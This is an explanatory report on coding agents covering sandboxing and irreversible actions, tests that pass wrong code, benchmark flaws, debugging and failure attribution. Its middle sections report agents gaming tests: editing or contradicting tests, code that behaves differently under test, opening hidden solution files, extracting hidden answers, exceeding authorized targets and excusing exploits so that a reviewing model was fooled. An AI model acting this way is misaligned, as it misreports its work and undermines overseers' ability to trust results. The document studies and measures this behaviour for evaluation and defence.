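Reading every prompt would take about 56 hours and reduce the risk only to about 16%. If a developer read with perfect attention, reading would be worthwhile under the rule and the data would be safe, but nobody reads 20,000 prompts that carefully. An account that can't delete the data takes perhaps an hour to set up and protects against all 20,000 actions equally. A barrier is therefore necessary whether or not reading the prompts is worthwhile under the rule.

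Agents have less reason to ask before taking actions that can be reversed. Zhong and colleagues propose letting the agent make such changes freely and reserving prompts for access that can't be reversed. They built a file system called YoloFS that keeps an agent's changes separate until the user accepts them. In 11 tests with hidden destructive side effects, the agents noticed and undid the damage in eight, and in the other three the user could still reject the changes. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often with YoloFS as without it, and users had to respond less often. YoloFS can't help with a deletion on a remote server, such as the one at PocketOS.

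In the web shop, the division might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Editing a file that is under version control | Yes | No prompt. The developer reads the diff afterward. |
| Changing the test database | Yes, by creating it again | No prompt. |
| Deleting files that exist only on the developer's laptop | Only with a copy | The software makes a copy before each session. |
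| Changing the production database | Only in part, since a backup lacks the latest orders | The agent's account can only read. A person runs the change after a trial on a copy. |
| Reading the password for the payment service | No, the shop has to replace the password | The password is not on any machine the agent can use. |
| Sending an e-mail to all customers | No | The agent writes a draft and has no access to the mail server. |

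Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers and asked what would make them give agents more autonomy. Of the 175 usable answers, 66% mentioned reliability, but 34% also asked for firm limits on what an agent can do and 19% for ways to undo its mistakes.

A barrier such as a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits which files and networks a command can reach, may block a legitimate test or build. Developers then switch it off, sometimes permanently. But a sandbox can also reduce interruptions. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that automatic approval inside a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%.

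Irreversible actions seem rare enough for a developer to review each one. In a sample of nearly a million actions by agents that Anthropic's customers had built on its models, only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, though a Claude model made that judgment without seeing the systems involved. If the same share applied to the web shop, a developer would have to review about 160 of the 20,000 actions. Even then, approval shouldn't be the only protection, because the testers missed more than four out of five dangerous commands when they had seen only a few prompts. The web shop also needs a backup that the agent's accounts can't delete, and someone has to try restoring it before it is needed.

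## Code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Developers rely heavily on tests to judge whether an agent's code is correct, and some in the Microsoft interviews took passing tests as proof. METR (2026) examined whether this trust is justified by asking maintainers of well-known open-source projects whether they would accept agent-written code that had already passed its tests.

### What project maintainers accepted

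Maintainers decide which changes go into a project. Four maintainers of the Python projects scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 patches (sets of code changes) that agents had written for SWE-bench Verified problems. The agents ran on five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches, and the 31 they had failed served as a check on the tests.

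The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and either accepted each one or requested changes. METR didn't tell them whether a person or an agent had written each patch. The maintainers couldn't run the project's automatic checks, but they knew that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, which favored the agents.

For comparison, the maintainers reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They accepted only 68% of these, so differences in taste and changing standards account for a good part of any rejection rate. METR therefore divided the agents' acceptance rates by 68%. Even after this adjustment, the average success rate was 24 percentage points lower when judged by the maintainers than when judged by the tests. METR concludes that the projects would not have accepted about half of the patches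 that passed the tests.

The unadjusted figures are easier to picture. The agents passed the tests in about 56% of their attempts, and the acceptance rate was 35 points lower, at about 21%. The maintainers thus accepted

21 / 56 ≈ 38%

of the agents' passing patches, compared with 68% of the human ones.

Some rejected patches were correct. The maintainers gave one of three main reasons for rejecting a patch: it didn't solve the problem or had bugs, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for instance because it was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed far more tests than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found more passing patches from it that didn't properly solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, where GPT-5 was clearly weaker than the Anthropic models.

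Maintainers' fussiness about details probably doesn't explain most of the gap. METR also scored the patches by a looser standard, counting a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met this standard, but the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

The study is less informative about how useful agents are in practice. Each agent had one attempt, whereas a human contributor normally revises a patch after the first review, and many of the rejected patches may have needed little work. The gap ranged from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest, where one maintainer made all the decisions. The newest model dates from September 2025. The results suggest the gap was widening, but this depends on which models METR includes.

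### A discount function with three passing tests

An agent doesn't have to cheat for a bug to get past correct tests. Suppose the web shop needs a function that calculates what a customer pays. The requirement reads: "A discount code takes a percentage off the goods, up to €20 per order. Gift cards in the order are never discounted." The agent receives three tests, all with a 10% code:

| Order | Expected total | Rule it tests |
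|---|---|---|
| Goods for €80 | €72 | the percentage |
| Goods for €300 | €280 | the €20 limit |
| Goods for €50 and a €30 gift card | €75 | no discount on gift cards |

It writes this function:

```python
def order_total(goods, gift_cards, percent):
    if gift_cards > 0:
        return goods - goods * percent / 100 + gift_cards
    return goods - min(goods * percent / 100, 20)
```

All three tests pass, but the €20 limit is missing from the line for orders with gift cards. A customer who buys goods for €300 pays €280. If the customer also buys a €5 gift card, the total should rise to €285, but it drops to €275.

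That order would make a good fourth test. The developer can also test a property, a rule that holds for every input. Here, adding a gift card must raise the total by exactly the card's value. A script can check this on thousands of random orders and will find the mistake if some of them contain more than €200 of goods. The three examples are still necessary, because a function that never gives a discount also satisfies the property.

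Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, built 30 much larger tasks on the same principle, from a small file reader to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests for each feature on its own. Hidden tests then combined the features, without adding any requirement that the written specification lacked. The measure is

gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

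Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code scored 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. More rounds of work didn't reliably close the gap. The gap tended to be larger in larger programs. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size, though size was only a rough predictor. One likely reason is that the number of feature combinations grows faster than the number of features. Ten features need ten separate tests but form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950.

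Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap reward hacking, which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what it is meant to measure. The term is too broad, since the discount function could be an honest mistake, but it fits one of their cases, a 2,900-line "compiler" that stored the test inputs in a table.

### Tests that an honest agent must fail

The fake compiler is a case of test exploitation. Such cases are hard to count in ordinary projects because someone has to read the code and decide what the agent was doing. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids this problem by using tasks that an agent can pass only by exploiting the tests.

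Researchers had a model alter the tests for existing programming tasks so that they contradicted the written task. If the correct answer for some input was 2, the altered test might expect 3. In a second version, the original test stayed and a new one contradicted it, so no program could pass both without cheating. The instructions told the agent to follow the written task, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong. The researchers made both versions of 349 problems from SWE-bench Verified and 103 shorter puzzles. For the SWE-bench problems, they threw out altered tests that the original human solution still passed.

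On the SWE-bench problems with one altered value, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time, Claude Sonnet 3.7 70%, Claude Opus 4.1 54% and Claude Sonnet 4 48%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the puzzles. The Claude models mostly edited the tests. OpenAI's models more often left the tests alone and wrote code that behaved differently when tested, which is harder to notice in a list of changed files.

The setup made a large difference. These are rates of exploitation for the version with contradictory tests:

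| Change to the setup | Tasks | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instead of loose instructions | puzzles | GPT-5 | 92% | 1% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 66% | 54% |
| Strict instead of loose instructions | SWE-bench | Claude Opus 4.1 | 55% | 50% |
| A way to end the task and call a person | SWE-bench | GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| A way to end the task and call a person | SWE-bench | o3 | 49% | 12% |

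Strict wording alone did little to reduce exploitation on the realistic problems. Letting agents call a person helped much more with OpenAI's models, probably because agents in the standard setup had to keep working after every failure, but had much less effect on Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated exploitation, but the agents also solved fewer ordinary tasks. Making the tests read-only stopped agents from editing them without reducing performance on ordinary tasks, but the other methods of exploitation remained.

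These percentages don't measure how often agents exploit tests in everyday work, where an honest solution usually exists. An agent can also reasonably trust a test over a description, since tests often record decisions that nobody wrote down elsewhere. The instructions in ImpossibleBench ruled out that reason for following the tests.

### Newer models

The 2025 rates describe models that developers have largely replaced, but newer models still exploit tests. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) ran four of them, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, on ImpossibleBench, where the models exploited the tests in 78% to 100% of the impossible tasks. On *EvilGenie* (2025), another benchmark for this behavior, the same models did so in at most 2% of tasks. A model's rate therefore means little without the task and instructions used to measure it.

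Roth and colleagues' own benchmark has 89 tasks, each with a folder containing the solution and the tests, as if someone had left them there by accident. Software records whether the agent opens them. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 34.5% of tasks when the instructions didn't mention such files, in 15.9% when they included a general request to avoid unintended solutions, and in none when they explicitly banned access to solution or test files. Gemini 3.1 Pro responded less to the instructions and still went into the folder in 16.3% of tasks under the explicit ban.

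In the runs without any instruction, it is hard to call reading the files cheating, because the note in the folder describes them but doesn't forbid reading them. In one of these runs, Claude Opus 5 told the user that it had read the reference solution and offered to do the task again without it.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents worked on problems with a faulty test and were told not to cheat. GPT-5.6 Luna exploited the test in 4 of 68 cases. Adding one sentence to the instructions, saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, raised this to 30 of 68. Many developers would readily write such a sentence. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the instruction not to cheat in every case. It also reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see another agent's successful exploit.

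Training seems able to increase or reduce specification gaming. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that training models to reason increased it substantially. OpenAI says that in a company test with difficult or impossible tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorized target 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. That test measured whether models stayed within the limits of an assignment, so it is only indirect evidence about how they treat software tests. *CheatBench* (2026), which covers coding among other fields, found that current frontier models still have a high propensity to cheat.

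### Eleven hours or more than 270

Cheating also makes it hard to measure what an agent can do. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of the software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

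| How METR counts the cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

Leaving out the attempts in which a model took a shortcut, as the middle row does, removes all the data for several long tasks, which matter most for the estimate. Counting those attempts as failures is also a problem, because the model might have been able to complete the task without the shortcut. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

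### Correct code that fails

Tests can also reject correct code. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, choosing those that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of the audited problems had serious flaws in the tests or the description.

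The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that required one particular way of writing the solution. In one case, the tests called a function named `get_annotation`, which wasn't mentioned in the description, so a correct solution that gave the function a different name failed. In another 18.8% of the problems, the tests checked for behavior that wasn't in the description. One description covered a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

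OpenAI audited problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. It amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500, though there may be more among the problems that weren't audited. METR found far less sign of unfair tests. Of 27 problems with failed patches, maintainers would have accepted a failed patch for only one. Both results can be right, because a patch that fails an unfair test may also be wrong for other reasons.

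Some models passed the unfair tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one task, the model's reasoning showed that it remembered a required name, `edit_only`, from the software's release notes.

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. An automatic filter flagged 286 of its 731 public tasks. Agents and a researcher judged 200 of these broken, while a review by five engineers per task put the number at 249. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and withdraws the recommendation. By then the best models passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% are broken, the models must have passed broken tasks amounting to at least a tenth of the total. Some of those passes may be incomplete solutions that weak tests failed to catch.

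### What to check when the tests pass

A reviewer can begin with the test files in the diff. If the agent has removed a test or changed an expected value, the requirement should justify the change. Sometimes it does, as with the test in the Bun port that expected an error the new version no longer produced. Running the original tests on the new code shows whether it passes only because the agent edited the tests.

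Next, the reviewer should be able to work out each expected value without looking at the code. For goods worth €300, a 10% discount is €30, the limit reduces that to €20, and the total is €280. If nobody can derive a value from the requirement, either the test is wrong or someone made a decision without writing it down. The same check reveals tests that are too strict. The discount requirement doesn't mention a function called `apply_limit`, so a test that calls one should change.

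The hardest part is noticing what the tests leave out. A reviewer can list the rules in the requirement and look for pairs that never occur in the same test. For example, the discount has a limit and an exception for gift cards, but no test combines them. When an `if` sends some orders down a separate path, the reviewer can also check whether all the other rules still apply there. Tests should also cover exact boundaries, such as goods for €200. Test results don't cover the complaints about quality that led METR's maintainers to reject working code.

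### Review by a second model

Developers often give some of this work to another model. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini tested this by giving two Claude models the records of runs that had passed impossible tests. On the short puzzles, the models caught 86% to 89% of the exploits. On the SWE-bench problems, Claude Sonnet 4 caught 42% to 50% and Claude Opus 4 caught 57% to 65%.

Agents gave plausible excuses for some of the missed exploits. In one task, the agent was supposed to stop a program from using two outdated option names. The altered test still required the old name to take priority, so Claude Opus 4.1 wrote the code that way and cited compatibility with older versions. Claude Opus 4 accepted the explanation, although the code did the opposite of the assigned change.

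Vaid's AI reviewer did much better, approving only 1 of 172 exploits. The problems were small and each had one faulty test, so they probably resemble the puzzles more than the SWE-bench problems. Other agents could also read a record of the reviewer's decisions. After seeing an exploit there, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 of 172 agents exploited the test themselves. Teams that let agents share their work should therefore hide rejected solutions from later agents.

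Second models seem weaker than engineers at finding gaps in the tests. In the SWE-bench Pro audit, incomplete tests were the engineers' most common label for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% in the agents' review. Part of the difference may come from how the two groups assigned labels, since the engineers often chose several for one task.

The benefit also depends on whether the two models make the same mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 20 of 100 tasks wrong and a reviewing model overlooks 30% of errors. If the errors it overlooks are unrelated to why the agent went wrong, 6 remain. But if the reviewer shares the agent's misunderstanding in 10 of the 20 cases, it misses all of those and 3 of the others, which leaves 13. A developer who tests the reviewer only on mistakes it doesn't share will measure a 30% miss rate and expect only 6 errors to remain.

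These studies measured reviews, not tests written by a second model, but shared misunderstandings could affect both. Sumner's reviewing agents saw the code but not the first agent's reasoning. A model that writes tests can work from the requirement alone, without seeing the code or that reasoning. For the discount function, it might well write a test with €300 of goods and a gift card, since it hasn't seen the two separate paths in the code. If the shop had meant €20 per item but someone had written "per order" in the requirement by mistake, both models would get it wrong, and the tests would pass.

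## Finding the cause of a plausible error: a project built with 552 prompts

An error that gets past the tests usually shows up when someone uses the program. The developer can describe the symptom to the agent and ask for a fix, which is often enough. When it isn't, the agent may offer one reasonable explanation after another without fixing the bug. This happened to Giuseppe Destefanis, a software researcher at University College London, when he used Claude Code to build a data analysis application in five days without writing any code himself.

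### What the prompts contained

Destefanis's application helps researchers study data from software projects. It imports files, draws plots, compares datasets and exports reports. In early 2026, he described the work in a white paper, which Daniel Russo, a professor of software engineering, summarizes in *The New Engineering Judgment*. The finished program had 118 Python files and more than 200 tests. Russo thinks building it would normally have taken a small team several weeks.

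Destefanis used 552 prompts in 12 Claude Code sessions. The first 98 produced requirements, a work plan and a 68-page description of the architecture, but no code. Claude reread the description whenever its context window had overflowed. About 8% of the prompts dealt with Claude's habits, such as adding unnecessary complexity or changing things that already worked. Another 79, or 14.3%, gave direct technical or logical guidance, including diagnoses, corrections to the data model and repairs described in plain language. Destefanis tried out the program himself before every commit.

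In *Building with Claude Code (without touching the keyboard much)*, Hultberg (2026) says he recognizes the white paper's pattern from his own work, including the need to push back when Claude misreads a situation. He is a product manager who builds web applications with agents but isn't a developer.

The 14.3% is a share of prompts, so a one-line diagnosis that saved a day counts as much as a remark about a field name. It comes from one person working in his own field, and there is no comparison project without such guidance. Nobody tested whether another model, or the same model with better information about the running program, would have found the answers, so the case doesn't support Russo's conclusion that the thinking behind the code was "irreducibly human".

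Other projects built by prompting alone have also produced working programs. Fayed and Fayed (2026), in *Prompt-Driven Development with Claude Code*, describe a 7,420-line framework for text-based user interfaces that took about ten hours to build. *Vibe Coding with Google AI Studio Case Study* (2026) covers an app for managing school trips and concludes that the tool still makes significant mistakes but can get non-programmers to a usable result. Each account was written by the people who did the work, and abandoned projects rarely become papers.

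### The bug that a single condition fixed

The most persistent bug in Destefanis's project concerned what Russo calls session isolation for plots, which means that plots from one session (a unit of work inside the application) shouldn't appear in another. Claude's debugging didn't solve the problem, so Destefanis solved it by writing "if session_id equals selected session, show it". According to Russo, problems that had taken more than 15 prompts disappeared immediately when Destefanis stated the logic this way.

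Russo and Hultberg report that Claude kept blaming the browser cache, the copies of pages that a browser stores to avoid loading them again. Claude did so at least five times during the project and returned to the idea after Destefanis had disproved it. He calls this "hypothesis anchoring". Some of these diagnoses may have concerned the session bug, but neither Russo nor Hultberg links them to it or lists Claude's attempts at it.

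An invented version of the bug shows how such attempts can go wrong one after another. Session A has two plots and session B has one. A user selects B and sees all three plots, because the server sends every one it has. The table lists repairs an agent might well try.

| Repair | Why it looks reasonable | Why the bug stays |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the browser not to keep copies of the page | Plots left over from A look like an old copy. | The server sends three plots every time. |
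| Clear the screen before drawing | The old plots might still be on display. | The page draws the same three again. |
| Load the plots again when the user changes session | The page might have missed the change. | It loads the same list. |
| Store the session number with each plot | The program needs it to tell the plots apart. | No code uses the number to choose plots. |

Each of the four repairs fixes a real kind of bug, and the last one is necessary. The program runs without errors after all four. If the user responds to each attempt with "still shows the wrong plots", the agent learns only that its latest guess failed.

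Destefanis knew which plots a person looking at one session should see. To know that, he had to understand what the application was for, but not which file contained the mistake. His sentence also gave Claude a rule instead of another symptom, and the agents in the TiGanEval experiments also did better with rules than with complaints.

### Agents that repair the symptom

A year before the white paper, Birgitta Böckeler of the software consultancy Thoughtworks had collected similar cases from her work with coding agents. *The role of developer skills in agentic coding* (2025) includes two that involve Docker, a tool that packages a program with everything it needs to run. In one, a build failed and the agent changed the setting for the processor type. The actual cause was a folder of installed packages copied from a machine with a different type of processor. Böckeler had seen this problem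 many times and quickly redirected the agent.

In the other case, a build ran out of memory and the agent raised the memory limit without investigating why the build needed so much. This error is more troublesome than changing the wrong processor setting, which leaves the build broken, so somebody keeps looking for the cause. A higher memory limit may make the build work, but the underlying problem then returns, perhaps affecting a colleague who doesn't know about the earlier change.

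Böckeler's examples are anecdotes about tools from early 2025, but studies from 2026 describe the same behavior. *DiagEval* (2026) describes an agent testing an office application whose dashboard showed six tasks while the task list showed four. When the agent resumed in the same context, it recounted the rows of the list and got the same result three times. A separate attempt tried the status filters and found one task not started, three in progress and two completed, six in total. The agent that recounted the rows was repeating a check that couldn't resolve the discrepancy, much as Claude returned to the browser cache.

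*JustDiag!* (2026) describes a case more like that of the memory limit. A diagnostic system investigated a slow server, named overloaded disk writes as the cause and closed the case as resolved. In the reference account, the problem began with a burst of network traffic, which used up the processor and probably led to the disk activity. If that account is right, the system mistook an intermediate effect for the original cause. It had looked at 20 of the 53 available measurements. Parts of the reference account are careful guesses, so the case is better treated as an illustration than as a proven error.

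Missing information seems to be part of the trouble. *Holmes* (2026) compares a system for diagnosing mobile app crashes with the common habit of pasting an error report into a chatbot. Without the project's code and the state of the program when it crashed, models' explanations of how a symptom related to a defect were only guesses. Adding logs, code and the state of the running threads made the diagnoses more accurate. An agent that can inspect the running program therefore has a better chance of finding the cause than Claude would have had with descriptions of Destefanis's screen.

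### A diagnosis, step by step

The following procedure is for finding first the code defect and then the process fault, which is the reason the agent produced the defect. The details of the session bug again come from the invented version.

1. Reproduce the failure.
2. Write down the expected result without the model's help.
3. Locate the code defect.
4. Find the first wrong step in the trajectory.
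5. Classify the process fault.
6. Change one thing.
7. Rerun.

To reproduce the session bug, the developer creates the two sessions, selects B and sees three plots. A small case like this is better than the real data, where a misplaced plot is hard to spot among 40 others. If the failure appears only sometimes, the developer should count how often, because without that number a later success is weak evidence that the bug is fixed.

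The expected result is a single plot, which belongs to B. The developer should decide this before the agent explains the failure, because a fluent explanation can make the wrong output look intended. At Thoughtworks, Claude Code spent just over three minutes extending CodeConcise, a tool that turns source code into a graph, and all the tests Claude Code had suggested passed. The team's own tests then found that the graph lacked the file structure and the links between functions that call each other. For *FlowCheck* (2026), researchers wrote down what four small web applications should do before three AI systems built them. They found 23 distinct failures, including at least one in every application and at least one from every AI system.

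Locating the defect means finding a check on which the competing explanations disagree. If the browser cache is to blame, a request sent straight to the server will return one plot. If the server fails to select, the same request will return three. This takes a minute and would have ruled out the cache for good. The server returns three, so the defect is in the code that builds the list:

```python
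# with the defect
plots = all_plots

# corrected
plots = [p for p in all_plots if p.session_id == selected_session]
```

The developer then goes back through the trajectory to the step where the agent first wrote this list without a condition. The failed repairs came later and belong to a second failure, the misdiagnosis. The agent's first wrong step there was to name the cache as the cause without sending the request. The two failures may well have different process faults.

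The next table sorts the possible faults behind the missing condition or its failed repair.

| Process fault | What the trajectory would show | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | No prompt or document states that a plot belongs to one session. | Add the rule to the architecture document. |
| Context | The document has the rule, but it wasn't in the agent's input at that step. | Have the agent reread the rule before it works on plots. |
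| Tool result | The server's response listed three plots, and the agent reported that the selection worked. | Have a test compare the response with the expected list. |
| Reasoning | The agent had the rule and the response, and still blamed the cache. | Ask for a second explanation and a check that separates the two. |
| Test exploitation | The agent changed the test so that it expects three plots. | Restore the test and make it read-only. |

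The published accounts of Destefanis's project don't show which of these applied. A context fault is possible, because one of his sessions ran to 222 prompts and overflowed more than ten times, and each time a summary of 200 to 400 lines replaced the earlier conversation. *Beyond Skill Evolution* (2026) divides context faults by whether the information is missing, degraded, buried or polluted. A rule shortened in a summary is degraded, while a rule on page 50 of a document the agent has just read in full is buried. Rereading helps when a rule is degraded but may not help when it is buried.

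Some context faults are outside the developer's control. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, relays Anthropic's explanation that two months of complaints about Claude Code were caused by three faults in the surrounding software, not by the models. One fault dated from 26 March. Anthropic had meant to clear Claude's older reasoning once, when a user resumed a session after a break of more than an hour. Because of a bug, the software went on clearing it at every turn, so Claude seemed forgetful and repeated itself. A developer could not have fixed this by rewriting the instruction file.

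Changing one thing at a time is tedious, so a developer may add the rule, start a fresh session and switch to a newer model all at once. If the next attempt works, the developer won't know which of the three changes to keep, and an unnecessary rule left in the instruction file takes up space in every later task.

### Why one good rerun proves little

Rerunning the corrected program tests whether the defect is gone. The program does the same thing with the same input, so one run with sessions A and B is enough for that case. Testing whether the process fault is gone takes more than one run of the agent, because an agent can choose different steps each time and may succeed even though the fault is still there.

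Suppose an agent forgets the session rule in 30% of its attempts. The developer adds a line to the instruction file, runs the task again and gets a correct result. Without the new line, the agent would have had a 70% chance of the same success. If the line has no effect, the chance that n reruns all succeed anyway is

0.7^n

For five reruns this is 17%. Eight reruns bring it down to 5.8%, and nine are needed to get below 5%. The number grows quickly when failures are rarer:

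| Failure rate without the change | Reruns needed to get below 5% |
|---|---|
| 50% | 5 |
| 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |

The 5% is the chance of seeing only successes if the change did nothing. It isn't the chance that the change did nothing, which also depends on how good the diagnosis was. If the developer thinks there is an even chance that the line removes the fault completely and otherwise does nothing, one good rerun raises that from 50% to

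0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 59%

Five good reruns raise belief in the diagnosis to 86%, and nine raise it to 96%. A developer who started with only a 20% belief would be at 26% after one good rerun and 86% after nine. Work on the diagnosis therefore reduces the number of reruns needed.

All of this assumes that the developer knows the failure rate, which they rarely do after a single failure. They can estimate it by also rerunning the task without the new line. Suppose the agent fails in three of ten runs without the line and in none of ten with it. Chance could still explain this difference. If the line had no effect and three of the 20 runs were bound to fail, all three would be among the ten without the line about 10.5% of the time.

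For a one-off task, none of this is worth doing, and the developer just adds the condition and a test for it. Repeated runs are worthwhile when the instruction file applies to hundreds of later tasks, or when the same kind of error has already recurred.

*Beyond Skill Evolution* points out that repeating a whole task is expensive and that the results are hard to interpret, since later steps can turn out differently for reasons unrelated to the change. The system it describes edits what the agent sees at a single decision point and replays from there. In the session example, the developer could restore the conversation to just before the agent wrote the list, add the rule and ask for that one step ten times. This would show whether the rule affects the step, but not whether the agent would still have the rule in its context 200 prompts later.

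### Finding the first wrong step automatically

Reading a trajectory takes time, so a program that pointed to the first wrong step would be useful. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) made finding that step a measurable task. They call a step in a failed run a decisive error if correcting it, and letting the later steps follow correctly, would have made the run succeed. If there are several such steps, the earliest counts.

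Researchers collected 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems, mostly on questions that require web research. Three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run, which took 84 hours in total, just under half an hour per failure. Each expert was unsure about 15% to 30% of their own annotations, so the three discussed the doubtful cases until they agreed.

The researchers then tried three ways of having a language model, mainly GPT-4o, read the records. The figures are averages over two types of system, with and without giving the model the correct answer to the question.

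| Way of reading the record | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| Whole record at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Deciding which half contains the error, then halving again | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| One step at a time, stopping at the first error | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best result for finding the correct step was barely above guessing, and reading the whole record at once did worse than guessing. All three methods scored close to zero on records of 93 to 130 steps. The two reasoning models in the study, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, also scored low. On the harder type of system, o1 found the correct step 13.8% of the time, compared with 7.9% for GPT-4o and 6.9% for R1.

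A near miss can still narrow the search considerably. In the longer records, a model that read everything at once came within five steps of the decisive error in 43% of cases. The three methods also agreed with the experts on which agent made decisive errors most often overall. A team with many failures might therefore use such a tool to decide where to look first, even though it can't trust the tool's answer for any single run.

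GPT-4o is an old model, and the records were not about programming. *TrajAudit* (2026) deals with coding agents, and its accuracy depends strongly on where the error lies. It found the exact step in 54% to 57% of cases when the error was between 35% and 65% of the way through a run, but in only 19% to 26% when the error was in the first fifth of the steps. After an early mistake, all the later steps build on the same false assumption, so the record shows no clear point where the run went wrong. TrajAudit then tends to name the step where the effects become obvious. The false assumption about `subtotal` in the web shop was an early error, and a person reading the record would probably find it hard to spot too.

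Higher figures may also be hard to reach because a failed run usually has more than one error. *CatchBench* (2026) describes a collection called TRAIL, in which people marked 841 errors in 148 runs, or about 5.7 per run. It also describes Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to the 2025 dataset, with 12,326 runs into which researchers inserted an error. The researchers therefore know where that error is, but it may be easier to notice than one that came from the agent's own misunderstanding.

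Other researchers test suspected steps by replaying them instead of relying on a person's label. *ReplayRCA* (2026) notes that reported accuracies for finding the exact step remain low. It changes a suspected step, replays the run and uses the outcome to judge whether the suspicion was right. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) also accounts for chance by having the same model redo one step repeatedly and measuring how the distribution of outcomes shifts. So far its evidence comes from artificial cases in which the true cause was known.

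Replay is harder to use when the error is an omission. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) defined the decisive step as the earliest change to a database after which the correct result could no longer be reached. Some failed runs had no such step because the agent had never done something it should have done. For those runs, the researchers marked the point where the agent gave up. Under this definition, few coding failures would have a decisive step, since an agent can nearly always edit the code again. The missing session condition is also an omission. No line in the program was wrong, and the agent could have added the condition at any later point.

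### The agent's own explanation as evidence

An agent's written reasoning is most useful as a pointer to something the developer can check. *TRACE* (2026) describes a system that diagnoses failures of a company chatbot in this way. When the chatbot's reasoning contains a phrase such as "According to the KB" (knowledge base), the system looks up the entry to see whether it is wrong. Similarly, if a coding agent's reasoning contains a claim about what `subtotal` means, the developer can check the trajectory to see whether the agent had opened the definition before making the claim.

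A model's reasoning sometimes reveals a cause that isn't visible in the code, such as GPT-5.2's memory of a name from the release notes. The reasoning can also hide the cause, as it did in the ImpossibleBench study when an excuse about compatibility misled a second model.

It also matters when the agent wrote the text, because only reasoning written before an action can have influenced it. When a developer asks for an explanation afterward, the agent produces it from whatever record is still in its context window, and the easiest text to produce is a story that fits that record. The Replit agent's confession was an explanation of this kind.

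An agent also can't report a cause that left no trace in its input. During the weeks when Claude Code was clearing Claude's earlier reasoning, Claude had no record of the deletions. If a user had asked why it kept repeating itself, any answer would have been a guess, however sensible it sounded. The same applies to a requirement nobody wrote down. TrajAudit's results fit this, since it did better when faulty reasoning had led to visible code or tool use than when the error stayed implicit in an early plan.

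A developer can test an agent's diagnosis by removing the supposed cause. If the agent says the browser cache is causing the session bug, the developer can switch the cache off, show the agent that the three plots still appear, and ask again. An agent whose diagnosis depended on the evidence should now give a different one. Claude blamed the cache again after Destefanis had ruled it out, which suggests that its diagnosis depended little on the evidence on his screen.

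## Review capacity at a firm that asked its developers to double their output

When agents produce more code, developers may not have enough time to trace errors to their causes or to read all the changes that turn out to be fine. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a company where this happened. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked the engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The company measured this by the number of merged pull requests per engineer per month.

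The company sells software to other businesses and has several hundred people in research and development. It gave the researchers, who don't work there, its records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

### Twice as many pull requests

In the first four months of 2025, an active developer opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026 the average was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

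The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 changed lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%, which suggests that developers weren't raising their output just by splitting work into smaller pieces. Additional working days explain at most about a fifth of the gain. He et al. acknowledge that none of this shows how much the extra code accomplishes.

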